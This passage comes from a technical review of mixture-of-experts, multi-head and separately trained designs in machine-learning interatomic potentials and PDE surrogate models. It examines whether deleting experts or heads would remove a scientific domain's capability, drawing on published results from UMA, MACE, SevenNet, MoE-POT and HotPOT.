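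UMA-S-1.2 improves on its predecessor, UMA-S-1.1, in many of these tests. Its energy error on a set of complex alloys is 17.2 meV per atom, compared with 24.9 for UMA-S-1.1 and about 20 for each of the two materials specialists. It has 64 experts instead of 32, but also separate output heads, more training data and a different training procedure, so the extra experts may not be responsible for the improvement.

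### What routing by element separates

UMA's experts are linear, but other kinds are possible. In *Mixture of Experts Architectures for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of expert within one network, DPA3. DPA3 describes atoms only by quantities that stay the same when the structure rotates, so its experts can be nonlinear without breaking rotational symmetry. Each nonlinear expert applies its own weights and then a nonlinear function before the layer adds up the results.

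Nonlinear experts can compute functions that linear ones can't. Suppose two experts multiply their input by 2 and −2, each has a weight of 0.5, and a function replaces negative numbers with zero. Nonlinear experts apply the function before their outputs are combined, so inputs of 1 and −1 both give 1. Linear experts would merge into 0 before the function is applied, so their output would be 0 for every input. But nonlinear experts can't be merged into a single matrix.

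In Liu and colleagues' experiments, nonlinear experts were better only when the model also had shared experts, which process every atom. With 64 experts, eight of them active for each atom, the model's energy error was 0.926 times that of an ordinary DPA3 model when no experts were shared. The ratio fell to 0.673 when four of the active experts were shared, and to about 0.657 with six. The number of weights and the amount of computation stayed the same throughout. The model therefore became more accurate as more of its active weights moved into the shared experts, which nobody can remove without affecting every element.

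Most of the improvement over the ordinary model came from size rather than specialisation. Liu and colleagues also trained a wider dense model, with about as many weights as the expert model used when four experts ran for each atom. Its energy error was 18.1% lower than the ordinary model's. The model with 64 experts, two of them shared, had an error 5.8% lower than the wider dense model's.

Liu and colleagues also compared element routing, which chooses experts for each atom based on its element, with global routing, which gives every atom in the structure the same mixture of experts, as UMA does. With 64 linear experts, the relative energy error was 0.866 with element routing and 0.952 with global routing. Nonlinear experts failed to train with global routing. These results don't show that UMA should switch to element routing, because Liu and colleagues trained each model on a single dataset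 and their global router used only the average of the elements' features. UMA's router also has to tell datasets apart.

Routing by element divides the work among experts in a recognisable way. Liu and colleagues analysed a model trained on inorganic materials and found that the router gave similar scores to chemically similar elements. Lanthanides and actinides clustered together, as did the transition metals, and elements in the same column of the periodic table lay along a diagonal in order of atomic number. The analysis covered only the routed experts, since every atom uses the shared ones.

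MatRIS-MoE applies element routing to joint training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, combined 473 million structures from molecules, inorganic crystals, catalysts, molecular crystals and metal-organic frameworks. The network receives information about the dataset, as UMA does, but each element activates its own set of experts. An atom's element never changes during a simulation, so the active experts don't change either and the energy stays smooth. Zhou and colleagues used the largest version, which has 11.5 billion weights, only to measure computing performance. They fully trained only the small version, which has 1.09 billion weights and activates 190 million of them.

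The small version was about as accurate overall as UMA-M-1.1. Its error on a set of distorted molecules was 1.17 kcal/mol against UMA's 1.26, and its error for how strongly materials resist compression was half as large, at 7.3 GPa against 14.7. UMA did better on reaction energies at catalyst surfaces, with an error of 0.04 eV against 0.08. MatRIS-MoE activates almost four times as many weights as UMA-M, so better routing may not be the reason for its lower errors. The other two models in the comparison, SevenNet-Omni and the multi-head model MACE-mh-1, also learned several domains jointly, so these results are weak evidence of how MatRIS-MoE would compare with specialists.

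Routing by element does not separate scientific domains, because different domains share elements. Carbon occurs in drug molecules, in carbon monoxide on a catalyst and in metal-organic frameworks, and an element router sends the carbon atoms in all three to the same experts. OMat24 covers 89 elements and OMol25 covers 83, so most elements appear in both. Deleting the experts that platinum uses most would damage predictions for catalysts, alloys and platinum-based cancer drugs. An operator could not isolate dangerous chemistry by deleting an element's experts either, because nerve agents consist of common elements such as carbon, phosphorus and fluorine, which ordinary medicines also contain.

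### Assigning models to regions

Researchers can also divide the work by hand. In *Mixture of Experts Framework in Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Atomistic Simulations*, de Miranda Nascimento, Descoteaux and colleagues (2026) simulated carbon monoxide on platinum using two complete models for different regions, both built on the Allegro network design. A large model with 539,000 weights handles the surface, where the chemistry is complex, and a small one with about 51,000 weights handles the platinum inside. In the training data, a platinum atom goes to the small model if all its neighbours within 5 Å are also platinum, and every other atom goes to the large one. The assignment stays fixed during a simulation, so the total energy remains smooth.

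Element routing and UMA's mixture both use the same amount of computation for every atom, including atoms deep inside a metal. To speed up simulations, de Miranda Nascimento and colleagues divided the atoms between a large model and a small one. In a test with 1,040 atoms, the large model handled 440 and the small one 600, and the simulation ran more than twice as fast as with the large model alone. The combined model's accuracy was between that of the large model and that of the small model.

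The difficulty is at the boundary. Models trained independently can disagree about the same material, even if each is accurate on its own data. In this case the large model gave platinum a bulk modulus (its resistance to compression) of about 267 GPa, and the small one about 226 GPa. Where the two regions meet, such a mismatch creates stresses that don't exist in the real metal. De Miranda Nascimento and colleagues added a penalty for disagreement between the models on the inner platinum atoms:

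total loss = α × prediction error + (1 − α) × disagreement.

With α at 0.8, the two bulk moduli came out at 233 and 235 GPa, and the accuracy of the combined model hardly changed.

Each of these models can run without the other, unlike an expert in UMA. But deleting the small model would not remove the ability to simulate the metal's interior, because the agreement penalty trains the large model to match the small one there. Both models also learned from the same 2,446 structures of a single chemical system, so their success provides no evidence about the benefits of joint training across domains.

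### Has anyone removed an expert?

A search of preprints found no study that removed an expert from an atomistic model and measured what the model could no longer do. Meng, Zongo and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Accelerating Moment Tensor Potentials through Post-Training Pruning*, where they removed some of the mathematical functions that a simpler kind of potential uses to describe an atom's surroundings. They wanted a faster model, so they chose which functions to remove by speed and accuracy, not by domain. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) provides a warning from language models, describing one that lost some of its experts and then set up an electrostatics problem correctly but left out a necessary factor of one half.

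The experiment would be fairly easy to run on UMA, because Meta has released its weights, code and data. A researcher could zero the weights of the experts used most for OMol25, rescale the remaining weights, and measure the errors on all five datasets. If only the errors on molecules rose, a relearning test could show whether the loss of accuracy lasts.

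## What do separate output heads keep apart?

In a model with separate output heads, the head is the only part that learns from one dataset alone. Let θ stand for the backbone's weights and φₜ for the weights of the head for dataset t. Training minimises the sum of the datasets' losses:

L = Σ Lₜ(θ, φₜ).

Each head's parameters φₜ appear in only one term of the loss, but the backbone's parameters θ appear in every term, so the backbone's gradient is the sum of the gradients from all the datasets. Each dataset's gradient passes through that dataset's head before reaching the backbone, and the head's weights scale it.

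Take a backbone that computes a single feature, h = wx, and two heads that multiply it by 2 and by 0.5. If x and w are both 1, the predictions are 2 and 0.5. Suppose the targets are 3 and 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradients are then:

- dataset 1: (2 − 3) × 1 = −1 for its head, and (2 − 3) × 2 = −2 for w
- dataset 2: (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5 for its head, and (0.5 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.25 for w

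A training step of size 0.1 raises w from 1 to 1.225, and dataset 2 accounts for 0.025 of the rise. If an operator later deletes the second head, that 0.025 stays in the backbone.

### Heads that serve one main head

The multi-head version of MACE, a family of interatomic potentials, has this design. Batatia, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories*. Each head calculates the energy of an atom as

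E = R₁(h₁) + R₂(h₂) + E₀,

where h₁ and h₂ are the atom's features after the network's first and second layers. R₁ is a linear function, R₂ is a small network with one hidden layer, and E₀ is a reference energy for the element. Each head has its own R₁, R₂ and E₀, while all the heads read the same features.

Batatia and colleagues first trained the network on the inorganic materials of OMat24. They then trained several heads at once, on datasets ranging from 300,000 structures of small reacting organic molecules to 2 million of catalyst surfaces. To keep the network from forgetting inorganic crystals, they mixed in 10 million structures from the first stage. They did not freeze the backbone, so every dataset could change it.

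Batatia and colleagues want a single energy function for all of chemistry, so users of this model are not supposed to switch heads for each domain. They designed the training to pass knowledge from the other datasets to one main head, which reproduces PBE calculations. All their main results, including those for molecules and surfaces, come from this head. They report better accuracy on molecular, surface and crystal benchmarks, with no loss on materials.

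The closest single-head comparison is mace-omat-1, the same network before the multi-head stage. Older MACE models also lack several architectural changes, so a gain over them could come from those changes instead of the extra heads. Even mace-omat-1 had less training in total, so a gain over it could come from the additional training.

Deleting this model's molecular heads would not remove molecular chemistry from it. The main head would remain, and the purpose of the second stage was to make that head work on molecules.

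### Common and task-specific weights

SevenNet, another family of potentials, puts its task-specific weights inside the network instead of in a head. In *Optimizing cross-domain transfer for universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, Kim, You and colleagues (2026) divide the weights into a common set, θ_C, and a set for each task, θ_T. A task is a dataset, or a group of datasets with the same DFT settings. For a structure G, the prediction splits into two terms:

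f(G; θ_C, θ_T) = f(G; θ_C, 0) + θ_T · R.

The first term is the energy with the task-specific weights set to zero, which Kim and colleagues call the common potential energy surface. The second is everything the task-specific weights add. R is the average slope of the prediction as those weights grow from zero to their trained values, so it depends on the common weights too.

Training compares only the total with the DFT result, so many divisions between the two terms fit the data equally well. Suppose that method 1 gives a crystal's energy as 10 and method 2 gives a molecule's energy as 5. Method 1 would give 6 for the molecule, but the training data does not include that calculation. For simplicity, let each task's own weights add a constant to the common energy. Three possible outcomes are:

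| Training | Common energy (crystal / molecule) | Task 1 adds | Task 2 adds | Task 1's prediction for the molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 / 2 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Penalty on task-specific weights | 10 / 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Penalty, plus the molecule's energy by method 1 | 9.5 / 5.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 6 |

All three fit the training data perfectly. In the first row, however, task 1's weights have overfitted to crystals. They add 8 because that fits the crystal, but 8 is far too much for the molecule.

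Kim and colleagues discourage this outcome with a penalty on large task-specific weights. Their preprint, Kim, You and colleagues (2025), gives the penalty as

(λ/2) Σ|θ_T|², with λ = 10⁻⁶,

which they add to the usual errors in energy, force and stress. The common weights carry no penalty, so the cheapest way to fit a pattern that several datasets share is to put it in the common part. The second row of the table illustrates the remaining problem. With no calculations by method 1 on molecules, the model simply copies method 2. Kim and colleagues therefore recalculate a few structures from one dataset with the other dataset's settings, and call these a domain-bridging set.

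They tested both ideas on two datasets. MPtrj contains inorganic crystals calculated with PBE, and SPICE contains organic molecules calculated with ωB97M, a functional that requires more computation. The important test measured the force error on molecules calculated with PBE, which neither dataset contains.

All the joint models had similar force errors on the combinations in the training data, with or without a penalty. A specialist trained only on MPtrj had large errors on molecules with PBE, and every joint model did better. Penalising only the task-specific weights reduced the error more than penalising all the weights did, and the error fell steadily as the task-specific weights became smaller.

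For the bridging set, Kim and colleagues recalculated 0.1% of the SPICE structures with PBE. Training on only MPtrj and these structures did not give good accuracy. Adding the full SPICE dataset as a second task improved the results substantially, and combining joint training, the bridging set and the penalty gave the lowest error.

The penalty therefore improves transfer by making the separable part smaller. Kim and colleagues ran something close to a removal test: they set the task-specific weights to zero and calculated how the energy of two water molecules changes as they bind. With the penalty, the common weights alone gave a more realistic curve, closer to PBE. Deleting the task-specific weights from the better model thus removes less of the chemistry it has learned.

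The bridging set instead improved the contribution of MPtrj's own weights, while the common surface remained poor. Better transfer can therefore come from making the separable part more accurate, as well as from making it smaller, though the best model used both methods.

### A switch between methods of calculation

Kim and colleagues then trained SevenNet-Omni on 15 datasets containing about 250 million structures. Adding molecules and surfaces hardly changed its accuracy on crystals. Its combined score on Matbench Discovery was 0.849, against 0.845 for a version with the same architecture trained only on inorganic crystals. Joint training helped mostly outside the crystal domain, so a comparison on crystals alone would show almost none of its benefit.

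In this model, the task-specific weights mainly reflect the DFT method used. When Kim and colleagues plotted these weights, the tasks clustered by functional and by whether the calculations used the Hubbard U correction, an adjustment for certain metal compounds. One would expect this if the common weights hold the chemistry and the task-specific weights hold the differences between methods.

Results on molecules support this reading. One test measured the energy needed to twist a bond in drug-like molecules. SevenNet-Omni has task-specific weights for MPtrj and similar data, which is almost entirely inorganic crystals. With those weights, it matched the PBE functional about as accurately as it matched the ωB97M functional with its SPICE weights. Deleting the SPICE weights would remove the model's ability to reproduce ωB97M, but the model could still simulate molecules.

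Small weights can still have a large effect. SevenNet-Omni also learned from datasets that use r²SCAN, a functional that often agrees better with experiments than PBE does. Those datasets had only 0.8% as many structures as the PBE datasets. On a lithium battery material, switching the task-specific weights from PBE to r²SCAN lowered the force error, measured against r²SCAN calculations, from 0.065 to 0.024 eV/Å. A MACE model trained on largely the same r²SCAN data, but no PBE data, had an error of 0.078 eV/Å. The two models have different architectures, but Kim and colleagues attribute SevenNet-Omni's lower error to transfer from PBE.

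The switch worked less well where r²SCAN data was missing. None of the r²SCAN training structures were molecules. For the energy that holds molecular crystals together, the r²SCAN weights had an error of 0.190 eV per molecule, compared with 0.103 for the PBE weights, even though the reference values came from r²SCAN.

The choice of task-specific weights also matters when datasets contradict each other. Some datasets apply the Hubbard U correction whenever oxygen occurs together with cobalt or nickel. SevenNet-Omni makes large errors for oxygen-containing molecules on cobalt and nickel surfaces when it uses the weights for those datasets, but it gives sensible energies with the weights for a dataset that never uses the correction. So the task-specific part is useful because it resolves inconsistent labels.

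### Do the tasks share their features?

If the heads of a joint model use much the same features, the chemistry is in the shared part. Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*. They took the features that two models compute for the same atoms and fitted a linear map from one set to the other. The error of this map on other atoms is the global reconstruction error. A value of 0 means the first model's features contain everything in the second's, and a value near 1 means the map recovers almost nothing. They also calculated a local error by fitting a separate map around each atom's nearest neighbours in feature space, which allows for curved relationships.

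Their main comparisons used atoms from the test set of MAD, a varied collection of structures covering 85 elements:

| Features compared | Global error | Local error |
|---|---|---|
| Four potentials with different designs | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Four MACE models, each trained on one dataset | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Single-head MACE, used to reconstruct multi-head MACE | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Multi-head MACE, used to reconstruct single-head MACE | 0.35 | 0.10 |
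| UMA set to OMat24, used to reconstruct its other dataset settings | 0.49 | 0.34 |

UMA, which has experts and a single energy head in the version tested, builds the more task-specific features. Its features change more between dataset settings than those of MACE models trained entirely separately. The branches of DPA-3.1, a joint model for 31 datasets, stayed much more alike, with local errors of at most 0.14. Chorna and colleagues conclude that mixing experts encourages specialisation, while a fully shared backbone keeps the features similar. (DPA-3.1 is not a perfect example of separate heads. Chorna and colleagues describe a branch for each dataset, whereas Kim and colleagues describe a dataset label that enters the final part of the network.)

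Specialised features may make transfer harder. Kim and colleagues found that the accuracy of UMA's medium model on a given test often depended heavily on the dataset setting, whereas SevenNet-Omni's errors were more uniform. They attribute the difference to their penalty, but the two models also differ in training data and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the experts.

Similar features don't prove that joint training made them similar. The separately trained MACE models shared no weights, but their features were about as similar as those of the DPA-3.1 branches. The differences between single-head and multi-head MACE also don't come only from the heads, because the multi-head model has new kinds of layers too.

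A backbone can apparently acquire most of the features that an organic specialist uses without ever having an organic head, which is the biggest complication for anyone who wants to remove a domain. The evidence comes from two MACE models, a crystal model trained on MPtrj and an organic model trained on the molecules of SPICE. On organic structures, the crystal model's features reconstructed the organic model's features with a global error of 0.02, compared with 0.36 in the other direction. MPtrj is overwhelmingly a materials dataset, though it includes a few crystals with molecular components. A small reconstruction error does not guarantee accurate energies, however, because the energy may depend on details that contribute little to the overall variation.

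Some models trained only on inorganic materials do predict molecules well. One of them, eSEN-30M-OAM, was about as accurate as SevenNet-Omni on the bond-twisting test, and Kim and colleagues say that nobody has explained why. If a model can predict molecules without molecular training data, deleting the molecular head from a joint model is unlikely to stop that model from predicting them.

### What a new head can recover

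Deleting a head leaves features in the backbone that tend to contain more information than the head passed on. Chorna and colleagues compared the backbone's features with the last-layer features, which the head computes just before its prediction, in several versions of the potential PET. The average global error was 0.19 when they reconstructed the last-layer features from the backbone's features, and 0.29 when they did the reverse.

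The same study includes an experiment on reusing a backbone. Chorna and colleagues started from PET-MAD, a general potential trained on about 96,000 structures, and adapted it to lithium thiophosphate, a battery material, with a dataset of 4,088 structures. In one version they froze the backbone, replaced the head with a randomly initialised one and trained only that. These are the average errors on held-out structures:

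| Training | Force error (meV/Å) | Energy error (meV per atom) |
|---|---|---|
| PET-MAD unchanged | 76.0 | 208.3 |
| Original head retrained, backbone frozen | 58.3 | 7.0 |
| New head trained, backbone frozen | 58.4 | 7.2 |
| New head and backbone trained together | 49.7 | 4.8 |
| New network trained from scratch | 51.2 | 2.4 |

Starting with the original head made almost no difference. If the same held for a joint model, an adversary would need to do little more than train a replacement for a deleted head. The frozen backbone did limit accuracy somewhat, as the new head's force error was 14% higher than that of the network trained from scratch and its energy error was about three times as high.

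This experiment is not a relearning test, because no one had deleted a lithium thiophosphate head from PET-MAD and the new head had thousands of structures to learn from. Its features took more than 400 passes through the data to settle. An adversary with only 50 structures might do much worse.

The MACE models allow a more direct test. A researcher could delete the molecular heads from the multi-head model, freeze its backbone and train a new molecular head on 50, 500 and 5,000 structures. Training the same head on a frozen mace-omat-1, whose training included no molecular dataset, would show how much of the recovered accuracy depends on features learned from molecular data. The researcher would also have to test the multi-head model's remaining main head on molecules, because it might already work on them without retraining.

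### Private heads

Separate heads are better suited to keeping data private than to removing capabilities. In the MELLODDY project, pharmaceutical companies trained a shared backbone, and each kept its own heads private. A company's head turns the backbone's features into predictions for that company's experiments. A partner has the features but not the final weights that connect them to those experiments, and the company never has to hand over its measurements.

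The trunk still carries the influence of every company's data. In the example with two heads, the owner of dataset 1 knows that w started at 1 and that its own data added 0.2, so it can work out from the new value of 1.225 that dataset 2 added 0.025. With more partners, the same subtraction gives only the combined contribution of all the others. But a partner who sees one company's update separately learns something about that company's data, so privacy also depends on how many partners there are and who can see the updates. Companies that do not want to share updates could train whole experts separately and combine them later.

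Even if a company keeps its output head private, a partner with its own measurements for the same drug target can train a similar head on the shared trunk, whose features the first company's data helped to improve. The companies cooperate to get this improvement. But someone who wants to remove a capability needs the shared trunk to have learned as little as possible from the domain of that capability.

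## Do experts help when one model learns many physical equations?

A partial differential equation describes how a quantity that varies across space changes over time. Such equations describe air flow, the spread of heat and chemical reactions. Scientists usually solve them on a grid in small time steps, which can take a lot of computing. A neural network trained on finished simulations can produce similar results faster. It receives the latest frames of a simulation, often ten, and predicts the next one. Pre-training on several equations means training one network on simulations of all of them together, often before fine-tuning it on one.

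Take fluid flow and reacting chemicals. In a simple fluid, the vorticity w, which measures local rotation, follows

∂w/∂t = −u·∇w + νΔw + f,

where u is the fluid's velocity, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. The concentrations c of chemicals that react and diffuse follow

∂c/∂t = DΔc + R(c),

where D sets how fast they spread and R(c) how they react. Both equations contain Δ, which evens out differences between neighbouring points, so one set of weights could handle that part of both. The other terms have little in common. A moving fluid carries its own swirls along, while reactions create and consume chemicals on the spot.

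To forecast more than one frame, a model feeds its own predictions back in as input. Rollout error compares the whole forecast with the simulation:

rollout error = |prediction − simulation| / |simulation|,

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares over all grid points and frames. If the simulated values are 3 and 4 and the predictions are 3.3 and 4.4, the error is 0.5/5 = 0.1. Errors tend to grow during a forecast, because each prediction builds on the mistakes in earlier ones.

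### Learned routing

Training one model on several physics datasets together can greatly increase its error. In *Mixture-of-Experts Operator Transformer for Large-Scale PDE Pre-Training*, Wang, Xin and colleagues (2025) first tested FNO, an established network without experts. Mixing datasets that differed only in settings such as viscosity raised its average error by 80% compared with training on each dataset alone. Mixing three types of equation raised the error by up to 5,000%. *Eradicating Negative Transfer in Multi-Physics Foundation Models via Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) attributes such interference to sharp differences in the equations' mathematical structure.

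Wang and colleagues responded with MoE-POT, a routed mixture in which each layer has 2 shared experts and 16 routed ones. For each input, the router picks 4 of the 16 without a label identifying the equation. The team trained the model on six datasets: incompressible flow at two viscosities, compressible flow, shallow water, reaction and diffusion, and CFDBench, which collects flows through various shapes.

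The natural comparison is DPOT, a dense model with the same design except that each layer has an ordinary block in place of the experts. In the pair closest in active size, MoE-POT uses 90 million weights per input and DPOT uses 122 million. MoE-POT had lower rollout error on four of the six datasets, including 57% lower on compressible flow, but its error was 17% higher on shallow water and 19% higher on reaction and diffusion. The results split the same way for a larger pair with about 490 million stored weights each. One might have expected reaction and diffusion to gain the most from separate experts, because it is the least like the other five datasets.

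MoE-POT, the model with experts, was more stable than DPOT as the training mixture grew. When Wang and colleagues added six fluid-flow datasets, DPOT's error on reaction and diffusion rose from 0.037 to 0.072, while MoE-POT's rose only from 0.034 to 0.038. However, the DPOT they tested had 31 million weights and the MoE-POT had 166 million, 90 million of them active, so MoE-POT's extra capacity may explain its stability.

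The specialists in the main comparison are six small networks of other designs, with 0.5 to 25 million weights, each trained on one dataset at a time. Before fine-tuning, the best of them beat every size of MoE-POT on four of the six datasets, though only narrowly on CFDBench. On reaction and diffusion, a specialist with 1.1 million weights had an error of 0.012, against 0.030 for the largest MoE-POT. Because the designs differ, the benefit retained can't be calculated from these figures.

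Wang and colleagues also trained both designs from scratch on three further datasets and fine-tuned pre-trained versions on them, which allows a rough estimate. If DPOT trained from scratch is the specialist, pre-trained DPOT the joint model and pre-trained MoE-POT the modular one, the benefit retained is about 1.3, 1.7 and 1.0, so the mixture kept all of the gain from pre-training or more. But MoE-POT again seems to have had about three times as many active weights as DPOT, and fine-tuning on a single dataset makes each of these models close to a specialist.

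### What the router's weights reveal

The weights that the router gives to the experts can be used to identify which dataset an input comes from. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues averaged the weights given to each of the 16 experts, then assigned each new input to the dataset whose averages were most similar to the input's weights. With the weights from one layer, this method was right 97.7% of the time. The pattern emerged during training even though nothing in the training objective rewards telling datasets apart.

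This classification uses all 16 weights, although only the top 4 experts run. Suppose a model has four experts and runs the top two. The router gives weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to one equation and 0.5, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.15 to another. A classifier could use these weights to distinguish the two equations perfectly, even though the same two experts process both.

The router may also respond to the format of the data. Some simulations record one physical quantity and others up to four, and Wang and colleagues fill the unused places with a constant. But format can't be the whole explanation, because the two incompressible-flow datasets share a format and differ in viscosity.

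Even if each equation had its own experts, the shared experts and shared layers might compute most of its solution. If the shared parts predict 9.5 and the chosen experts add 0.5 to reach the correct value of 10, deleting those experts leaves an error of only 5%. Finding out what an expert contributes requires switching it off and measuring the errors. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports this test for a language model, but Wang and colleagues did not run it.

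*NESTOR* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence on which experts run. It describes a related model with two levels of routing, in which the upper-level router picks two of six experts for each simulation. For shallow water, the router picked experts 2 and 3 almost every time. Two sets of fluid-flow simulations always used expert 1, which shallow water and reaction–diffusion never used. Expert 0 was less exclusive, receiving about 23% of the selections for fluid flow and 29% of those for reaction–diffusion.

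Expert 1 would therefore be a good first candidate for deletion, since removing it would not affect the other two equations at that level. It is unknown whether the model would still predict flow, because Sun and colleagues compared versions of NESTOR with and without whole components but did not delete single experts. NESTOR's experts are again small networks of other designs.

### An expert for each family

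*HotPOT* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assigns an expert to each family of equations. The user specifies which family a simulation belongs to, so there is no learned router. A shared encoder processes the recent history of each physical quantity separately, and the expert then combines the quantities and predicts what happens next. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained the model on the same six datasets, which they treat as five families because the two viscosities of incompressible flow share an expert.

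Each expert consists of a learned predictor and a short, fixed program that computes the numerical update and has no trainable weights. For shallow water, the predictor outputs the change in height at each point, and the program subtracts the average change so that the total amount of water stays the same. If the predicted changes at three points are 3, −1 and 1, their average is 1, and the program applies 2, −2 and 0. For incompressible flow, the predictor outputs how fast the flow carries vorticity, and the program calculates the diffusion from the known viscosity. For CFDBench, the program uses the predicted velocities unchanged.

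Li and colleagues made 24 comparisons between HotPOT and MoE-POT, covering the six settings at two model sizes, before and after fine-tuning. HotPOT had lower rollout error in all of them, by 50.7% on average. The small HotPOT, with 17 million active weights, also beat the largest MoE-POT, with 288 million, in every setting.

The models match in active weights but not in stored weights, with 98 million stored in the small HotPOT and 30 million in the small MoE-POT. HotPOT also receives the name of the family and, for some updates, physical constants that MoE-POT has to infer from the frames.

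To measure the effect of the built-in numerics, Li and colleagues trained a version whose experts predict the next frame directly. These are the rollout errors of the small models before fine-tuning:

| Setting | MoE-POT | HotPOT without numerical updates | HotPOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible flow, low viscosity | 0.0682 | 0.0525 | 0.0315 |
| Incompressible flow, high viscosity | 0.00768 | 0.00625 | 0.00325 |
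| Compressible flow | 0.0105 | about 0.0096 | 0.00671 |
| Shallow water | 0.00640 | 0.00190 | 0.00177 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 0.0411 | 0.122 | 0.0150 |
| CFDBench | 0.00529 | 0.00211 | 0.00219 |

Without the numerical updates, HotPOT still beats MoE-POT in five settings. It keeps nearly all of its advantage on shallow water and CFDBench, and between a third and a half on incompressible flow. On reaction and diffusion, the version without updates is three times worse than MoE-POT. The remaining advantage cannot all be credited to separate experts, because this version also keeps the extra stored weights, the family label and the different encoder.

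The numerics may help mostly by breaking each prediction into smaller steps. For incompressible flow, Li and colleagues replaced the physical update with a loop in which the network repeatedly refines its own prediction. The loop achieved almost all of the physical update's improvement at low viscosity (error 0.0320) and about three quarters of it at high viscosity (error 0.00404).

The mean error over the six settings falls from 0.0324 to 0.0101 with the numerical updates, but the reaction and diffusion setting accounts for most of this drop. That setting is also unstable. Its error was 0.119 in a version that kept the updates but moved the shared layers, and the larger HotPOT did worse on it than the small one. Since each version had only one training run, the other five settings are a better guide, and their mean error falls from about 0.0145 to 0.0091.

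### Does sharing help at all?

Li and colleagues took their specialist baselines from the MoE-POT study, but one of their ablations provides much better ones. They gave each family its own encoder, so the families shared no learned weights and the model was in effect five specialists of the same design. The mean error was 0.0104, compared with 0.0101 for HotPOT with its shared encoder.

Sharing the encoder thus lowered the mean error by only 3%, which could easily be chance with one run per version. On shallow water, the specialist's error was 46% lower than HotPOT's. The benefit retained still can't be computed, because the team did not train a fully joint version of this design. The ablation suggests that most of HotPOT's advantage over MoE-POT does not come from learning several families at once, since five separately trained models reached about the same mean accuracy with 8% more weights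 in total.

Separate encoders did worse than a shared one in *Latent-MoE* (2026), which uses a fixed rule to assign experts by location within a simulation instead of by equation. The separate encoders gave the model's shared layers inconsistent features. Inconsistency between encoders does no harm in HotPOT, because each encoder feeds only its own family's expert.

Comparing HotPOT with MoE-POT gives only weak evidence on learned versus assigned experts, because the two models differ in too many other ways. A fair test would use the same network with a learned router and then with a fixed assignment. Both versions would have the same number of stored weights, and either both would use the same numerics or neither would use any.

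### Equations the model has not seen

A model doesn't need a new expert for a new setting of a familiar equation. Li and colleagues tested models on compressible flow at ten times the Mach number (speed relative to sound) of the training data, without further training. HotPOT's error over ten frames was 0.189, less than half of MoE-POT's 0.423 but still far above the error of 0.007 under familiar conditions.

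Each new family of equations requires a new expert. Li and colleagues added one for each of two wave datasets by attaching an untrained expert to the pre-trained encoder and training both on 16 to 128 simulations. Starting from the pre-trained encoder instead of a random one lowered the error by 6.5% to 8.4% on one dataset and by 0.6% to 16.4% on the other, so pre-training on other equations helped only a little. Because this training also changed the encoder, the old experts might not work as well with it afterwards.

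MoE-POT can learn about waves without a new expert. Its router sent one of the wave datasets mainly to existing experts, including one that it chose for every input. After fine-tuning on 16 to 128 wave simulations, MoE-POT had errors 17% to 26% lower than DPOT's. But the model may already use the experts that learn about waves for other equations, which makes its parts harder to separate.

### Redundant experts

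Routed experts can also end up doing the same work. *SPEAR* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) aims to find and merge such duplicates. Their model sends the smooth, large-scale part of each simulation through a shared branch and the sharp detail through a mixture of 12 experts, two of which run for each input. The experts are low-rank adapters on a common block.

To decide which experts to merge, the team fine-tuned the model on each dataset and compared the resulting changes in its weights. Experts count as similar if the datasets they serve require similar changes. Suppose one expert serves only dataset A and another serves only dataset B. If the changes for A and B have a similarity of 0.9, the two experts also have a similarity of 0.9, even though no input activates both. The merged expert is an average of the originals, weighted by how often the router uses each.

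Merging 12 experts into 6 did not raise the error on any of the 12 datasets and slightly lowered it on most. A simpler method, merging experts by their routing patterns, did nearly as well overall and better on reaction and diffusion. Sun and colleagues merged the experts after fine-tuning, which may have made merging easier because a model tuned to one dataset needs less variety among its experts.

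Other results also suggest that SPEAR needs few experts. When it was trained on six datasets with 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 experts, its average error ranged from 0.0196 to 0.0206, with no clear trend. A version without the expert module reached 0.0206, only 4% worse than the full model. The error reported for removing the whole branch for sharp detail is much higher, at 0.0350, but it appears to come from a different model rather than a controlled ablation. The six errors behind that average are identical to those that Wang and colleagues published for a small DPOT.

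SPEAR had the lowest errors on the two wave datasets, 0.0085 and 0.0066, about 10% lower than DPOT's. In the same comparison, MoE-POT's errors were 0.05 and 0.06, several times DPOT's, whereas Wang and colleagues found that MoE-POT did better than DPOT on waves. The training conditions probably differed. SPEAR's specialist baselines are small, separately trained networks like those in the other studies, so its benefit retained is also unknown.

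Redundancy makes it harder to remove specific knowledge from a model, because deleting one of two similar experts may change little. Merging duplicates first would leave fewer copies to find, but a merged expert may serve several equations. SPEAR performs only slightly worse when trained without experts, but this doesn't show how much a trained model would lose if its experts were removed, because a network that never had experts can store the same knowledge in other weights.

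None of these teams deleted an individual expert from a trained model and measured the effect on each equation. In HotPOT, deleting the shallow-water expert would not change predictions for the other four families, because those families never use it. The model could not simulate shallow water until someone trained a new expert. It is unclear how quickly that training would succeed. The wave experiments are an imperfect guide, because the encoder had never trained on waves but would already have trained on shallow water.

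## Can domain experts be trained apart and joined later?

The most thorough way to separate domains is to train their experts in separate runs. Developers first train a common starting model. Each team then continues training a copy on one domain, without seeing the other teams' data. The developers then join the results into one system.

There are three main ways to join separately trained domain experts. Let θᵢ be the weights of expert i and wᵢ its share, with the shares adding up to 1.

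- Averaging produces a single network with the weights Σ wᵢθᵢ, which costs no more to run than one expert.
- Output mixing runs the experts side by side and averages their predictions, Σ wᵢpᵢ(x).
- Routing places the experts' feed-forward blocks next to each other in every layer, and a router chooses among them for each token.

### Eighteen materials models and one gate

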